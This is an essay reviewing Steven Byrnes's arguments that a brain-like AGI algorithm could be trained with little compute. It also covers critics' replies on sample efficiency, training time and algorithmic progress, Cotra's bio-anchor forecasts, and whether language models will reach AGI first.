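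Byrnes objects that a program doesn't need a virtual neuron for every real one. The cortex contains clusters of about 100 closely connected neurons, called minicolumns, and he guesses that a programmer could write each cluster as a single unit. Nobody knows what a minicolumn computes, so his guess is hard to check.

Byrnes himself worries most that researchers might miss a principle that makes the brain efficient, build AGI without it, and make up the difference with far more computing power. He thinks this is the most likely way for his estimate to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more.

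### Why people need so little data

By the age of 12, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. People are much more sample-efficient, meaning they need less data to reach a given level of skill. If that is because people have a better learning algorithm, it supports Byrnes's view that researchers have yet to discover something important.

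In June 2026 a critic argued on the forum LessWrong that most of the difference has other causes:

- **Prior knowledge.** A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent 16 or more years learning about the world, with a head start from evolution. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and keys. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.
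- **Other senses.** A child also sees, hears and touches things. The critic estimated that the eyes alone send the brain 2.4e15 bits by the age of 12, about 15 times the information in a large text corpus.
- **Size.** Larger networks need less data. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while rumour gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos about 10 trillion parameters.
- **More computation per experience.** A program can learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. EfficientZero V2, which does this, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

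Developers could copy some of these advantages, but the critic thought copying most of them would take extra compute. The critic concluded that the best consumer card is at least 1,000 times too weak to train AGI, though it might be enough to run the finished system.

Byrnes replied that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet deafblind people and people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else. This is a good answer to the point about the senses, but it doesn't address the points about evolution or the size of the brain.

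He also thinks the driving comparison holds up when the algorithm gets the same preparation as a person, because no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The critic agreed that some ideas are missing but didn't expect them to be very exotic. They gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times more memory than the computer in a current Tesla.

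The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the gap more seriously. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he doubts that developers have made much progress on sample efficiency in recent years, and he thinks AI has improved mainly because they have given it more and better data. Patel also argues that the brain's size can't explain much. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the prediction error, or loss, of language models with a formula:

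L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. When developers split their compute well between model size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the A/N^α term, so the B/D^β term could nearly double without raising the total loss. With β at about 0.28, that would reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, which is tiny compared with a gap of 100,000.

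This calculation compares models with the same loss, and loss is an imperfect guide to ability. People are worse than language models at predicting the next word. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses from their initial training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A larger model might therefore learn some skills from much less data than the formula implies. If Patel is right, though, people learn in a way that enlarging current models won't reproduce. That fits Byrnes's view, but it doesn't show that the better method would take little computation.

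Byrnes says he expects low training compute mainly because of his estimate of how much computation the brain does, not because of sample efficiency. If that estimate is right, it already includes any mental practice, because replaying a chess game in your head uses the same brain, and some of the same 20 years, as new experience. The critic's factor of 1,000 is a guess about what extensions of known methods would need, so it could be correct even if the brain needs only 2e22 FLOP.

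## From discovering the algorithm to a forecast date

If training a brain-like AGI takes as little computation as Byrnes thinks, many companies can already afford it, and the price of chips no longer decides when it arrives. The date then depends on how long three other things take:

arrival = discovery of the algorithm + engineering + training runs

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimated only how long the engineering and the training would take. He guessed three to six years for the engineering and thought it plausible that training would add less than five. He called his ten-year figure for both only plausible, so he could still have thought the work would probably take longer.

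Without a date for the discovery, this isn't a forecast. Somebody who expects the discovery in 2030 would find brain-like AGI plausible before 2040. For anyone who expects it in 2080, cheap training hardly matters. Byrnes's route also gives only an upper limit:

date of TAI = earliest of (brain-like AGI, large language models, any other route)

### Engineering and training time

Byrnes based his estimate of three to six years on how long deep learning took to mature. The image classifier AlexNet started the boom in 2012, the main software libraries and Google's first specialised chips followed in 2015 and 2016, and by 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, with over a billion parameters. This took seven years, but a new algorithm could reuse much of what the field built in that time, including the servers, the expertise and investors' willingness to spend millions on one model. A commenter said that a team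 of three had needed less than a year to turn a rough paper into a fast, working learning algorithm, but their project ran on an old laptop, so it is weak evidence about industrial-scale training.

For the length of a training run, Byrnes scaled up from AlphaStar, which took 14 days to get through 1e23 FLOP:

14 days × (1e24 / 1e23) = 140 days

Fitting 30 years of experience into 140 days means learning about 80 times faster than a person. At the same rate of computation, the 2e22 FLOP that Byrnes now expects would take less than three days. Both figures assume that developers can spread the new algorithm across many chips as well as DeepMind did with AlphaStar.

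A comparison by AI Impacts gave him some reason to doubt this. It measured how many messages a computer can pass around a network each second, and by that measure the best supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain in real time, in which case training might take decades. But Byrnes thinks the measure assumes that messages go to random destinations, so nearly all of them have to travel between chips, whereas neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. If 400 chips simulate a brain together, each handles a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals stay inside it.

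By his rough count, this reduces the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. A different way of counting the fibres that cross from one cube to the next gave 17 times as many, which would still mean a reduction of more than a hundredfold. Byrnes says he is no expert on parallel computing.

Byrnes thinks one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many smaller experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, because it could work out the right settings from smaller models. One or two runs seems optimistic for a completely new algorithm, since nobody would know yet how well small experiments predict large ones. But the estimate allows five years, which is long enough for 13 runs of 140 days, one after another.

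### Whether copies can pool what they learn

One commenter thought the speed of a single copy wasn't very important. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once, each at an ordinary pace. A network can usefully average more experience before each update when the tasks are more complicated. The commenter cited a 2021 paper by Geiping and colleagues, in which an image classifier needed 3,000 updates when each used the whole dataset and 117,000 when each used a small batch. With unlimited hardware, needing fewer updates could make training 39 times faster.

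Byrnes turned this into a thought experiment. Suppose we make ten copies of a model much like an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking show, another builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can we combine everything they learned into one model that is no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn? He expected machine-learning engineers to say yes, because they do this all the time, and biologists to say no, because brains didn't evolve to do it.

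The commenter replied that biology provides no evidence either way, because animals can't split and merge and so wouldn't learn like this even if their algorithm allowed it. The commenter added that if you had to run through a maze full of deadly traps, you would want to watch as many other people as possible try it first.

Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would help, but he didn't know whether merging copies would reduce 30 years of experience to 15, five or two. Some learning has to happen in order. People have to learn multiplication before exponentiation, for example, and both long before advanced algebra.

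Another commenter noted that the brain somehow learns quickly from one experience at a time. An algorithm that learns so much from each experience might gain less from averaging thousands of them, so results from existing networks may not apply to it.

Byrnes said his post had assumed the worst case, in which copies can't merge. But AlphaStar learned from many games at once, so the 140-day figure isn't really a worst case. Without merging, a single mind would have to run 80 times faster than a person. He thinks this is feasible because chips are ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still run the mind 100 times faster than a person.

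### From obscurity to superintelligence

By 2025 Byrnes expected much faster progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* he also changed the end point to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

| | 2021 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People understand the algorithm | The new kind of AI still seems irrelevant to AGI |
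| End point | Well-tested systems for training TAI | Superintelligence |
| Research and engineering | 3 to 6 years | 0 to 30 person-years after the first impressive results |
| Training | Plausibly under 5 years in total | A couple of weeks per run |
| Total time | Plausibly under 10 years | 0 to 2 years |

For comparison, he says the scenario AI 2027 allows millions of person-years of research for the same gap in capabilities.

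The estimates differ partly because, in his 2025 estimate, Byrnes starts counting from a later point in development. He expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient while it still seems irrelevant, since nobody would wait through a year-long training run if a few months of programming could shorten it. Some of the three to six years of engineering may therefore come before the two years begin, so a forecaster shouldn't simply replace ten years with two.

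Byrnes also expects the last stage of development to go quickly. Large language models (LLMs) get useful abilities early by imitating what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in Go, so it would do little of note until researchers had solved most of the hard problems. He expects it would then pass human level with only a little more work. If researchers got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in some 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would make much more sense once they understood the brain's algorithm in outline.

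Byrnes now gives a forecast of "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. He bases this on his own sense of the field and adds "who knows!" He points out that it took only five years to get from the first LLMs to GPT-4, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. Given how far researchers have got, he doubts that anybody will get there in under five years.

A commenter found even ten years hard to justify, because neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and a stall in LLM progress wouldn't bring that discovery closer. Another replied that computation has only recently become cheap enough for people to experiment at the scale of a human lifetime, which they put at 3e23 FLOP. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, so most of the probability in Cotra's lifetime anchor falls within the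 next decade. Cheap computation makes the search for the algorithm easier but doesn't determine how long it will take, and this commenter gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if current progress fizzled out.

### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, is that if a much better algorithm existed, somebody would probably have found it already because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but far more people have been looking for better learning algorithms than for better suitcases.

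Researchers have been looking for the brain's learning algorithm since at least 1949, when Donald Hebb proposed the first learning rule for neurons. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, none of the biologically plausible rules proposed since then beats backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust a network's parameters. The essay quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who suggested that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than we do. The failure to beat backpropagation counts against Byrnes's "secret sauce", though we would also expect it if the right rule were hard to find. Byrnes relies mainly on the human cortex, which he takes as proof that important ideas about learning remain undiscovered.

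He also compared the search to the effort to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859 and carried a $1 million prize. He wrote that even billions of dollars might not have been enough to solve it, and that the proof might still turn out to be simple, because many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, as Rubinstein notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about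 76,000 lines.

Byrnes was right that a problem can go unsolved for a very long time and still have a solution. It's less clear that he was right about simplicity. The first proof was far longer than necessary, but 76,000 lines is still a lot, and mathematicians have only begun to work out a readable version.

### Early versions on large clusters

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first versions of a new kind of AI to be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the computation a brain does in a human lifetime to match top experts. Developers would run them on large clusters and combine them with LLMs. He expects somebody to use far more hardware than a gaming card to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on such a card.

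Greenblatt doesn't think a simple algorithm has to be quick to develop. He says you could explain the core of a modern LLM in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to develop. Go programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computation to go from the level of a skilled human to far above the best player.

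Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like system. If Alice had a module in her brain that made her say whatever she had heard Bob say in the same situation, it would probably get in the way of her understanding him. He compares LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played fairly well until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt answered that this comparison fits his own view better, because it implies that LLMs will first automate a good deal of human work, and that the new approach will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best humans.

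Another commenter argued that evolution builds brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so if the brain's algorithm combines 20 innovations, an AI with half of them should already be worth something. Byrnes replied that such an AI might be worth something but still do nothing LLMs can't, in which case few people would notice it. Someone else pointed out that if you copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, it might not run until you added the last piece, even though engineers had developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked.

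Companies could afford to train Greenblatt's early versions. A thousand times Byrnes's estimate of 2e22 FLOP is 2e25, less than some companies used for single training runs in 2026. It's unclear whether anybody would use that much compute on an algorithm that hadn't yet outdone LLMs at anything. If small experiments looked promising enough, a company could skip much of the optimisation and reach TAI sooner than Byrnes's engineering estimate suggests. Greenblatt's objection is therefore a much stronger argument against a sudden jump than against an early date.

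### How much improvement comes after the discovery

Greenblatt expects progress to be slow partly because it takes time to make an algorithm efficient. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes examined whether this had been true of LLMs. Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If those gains came from a long series of small discoveries, a brain-like algorithm might need a similar series.

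Byrnes thinks the estimate is misleading. He draws on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The key innovations they tested in small-scale experiments accounted for less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of ten.

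Much of the rest depends on scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, has a larger advantage over its predecessor in larger training runs. If that advantage were ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, Epoch's method would record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even with no change to the algorithm.

Apart from the Transformer, Byrnes thinks the core learning algorithm has become only about ten times more efficient since 2018. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 for $73 of training, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. That is a 600-fold saving, which he splits roughly as follows:

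6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Others count much more as algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025, a figure that includes gains from the training that follows the initial text prediction. A commenter on an earlier version of Byrnes's post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, also wanted to count that later training, because it lets a small model match a much larger one that hasn't had it. Byrnes agrees that it matters but doesn't think anyone can sensibly measure it as efficiency.

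Byrnes also sets aside better data, because he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to get its abilities from training data as LLMs do. That is reasonable, but a brain-like system could have its own long series of improvements, for example in its rewards. Byrnes himself says the history of LLMs isn't very strong evidence either way.

Byrnes thinks a hasty first implementation might use its hardware 20 times less efficiently than a good one. If the algorithm could also be made ten times more efficient, a training run that would cost $200,000 with both improvements would cost $40 million without them. That might put off an academic lab, but it wouldn't delay a large company.

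### What happened to Cotra's dates

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median date for TAI from the 2050s to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander shows that she had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the rate based on Epoch AI's data was 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers and then rounded its rate of progress down. She said at the time that she had spent less effort on this part of the model than on any other.

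Alexander combines algorithms, spending, chip prices and longer training runs into a single measure of effective computation. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

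Byrnes disputes the kind of estimate that Alexander relies on here, but his objection doesn't make Cotra's dates more plausible. If Transformers' advantage grows with the size of training runs, companies gained that advantage when they built larger models, whether or not we call it algorithmic progress.

The choice of biological anchor mattered much less. Alexander says keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the model's results, so the forecast didn't need more weight on the lifetime anchor. Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised Cotra's method partly because he expected a new kind of AI to make her calculations irrelevant. Alexander sees no such shift so far. TAI now looks closer than Cotra predicted because existing methods improved quickly, which isn't evidence that a brain-like algorithm is near.

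### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that LLMs would never scale to superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he didn't argue for this and acknowledged that he could be wrong. He thinks an AI should count as AGI only if it can write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He believes that LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human text, and that this quickly takes them to the limit of what people already know. He doesn't see how they would get much further.

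The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence against such a limit, because nobody knew how to prove it. It is weaker evidence that LLMs can run a company, because Lean can check whether a proof works, while a founder may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Alpöge was also involved in the proof, and Byrnes's test allows no human help.

The proof is also relevant to how soon somebody might discover the brain's algorithm. Byrnes expected LLMs to help with that discovery only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do, but a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably do more. Researchers can also test a proposed learning algorithm by running it and seeing what it learns, and if Byrnes is right about training compute, each test would need little of it. LLMs might therefore speed up the development of brain-like AGI even if they never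 reach AGI themselves.

Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether people or LLMs discover the algorithm, because he worries mainly about what happens afterwards. But the answer affects the forecast date, since he chose his range of 5 to 25 years without expecting much help from LLMs.
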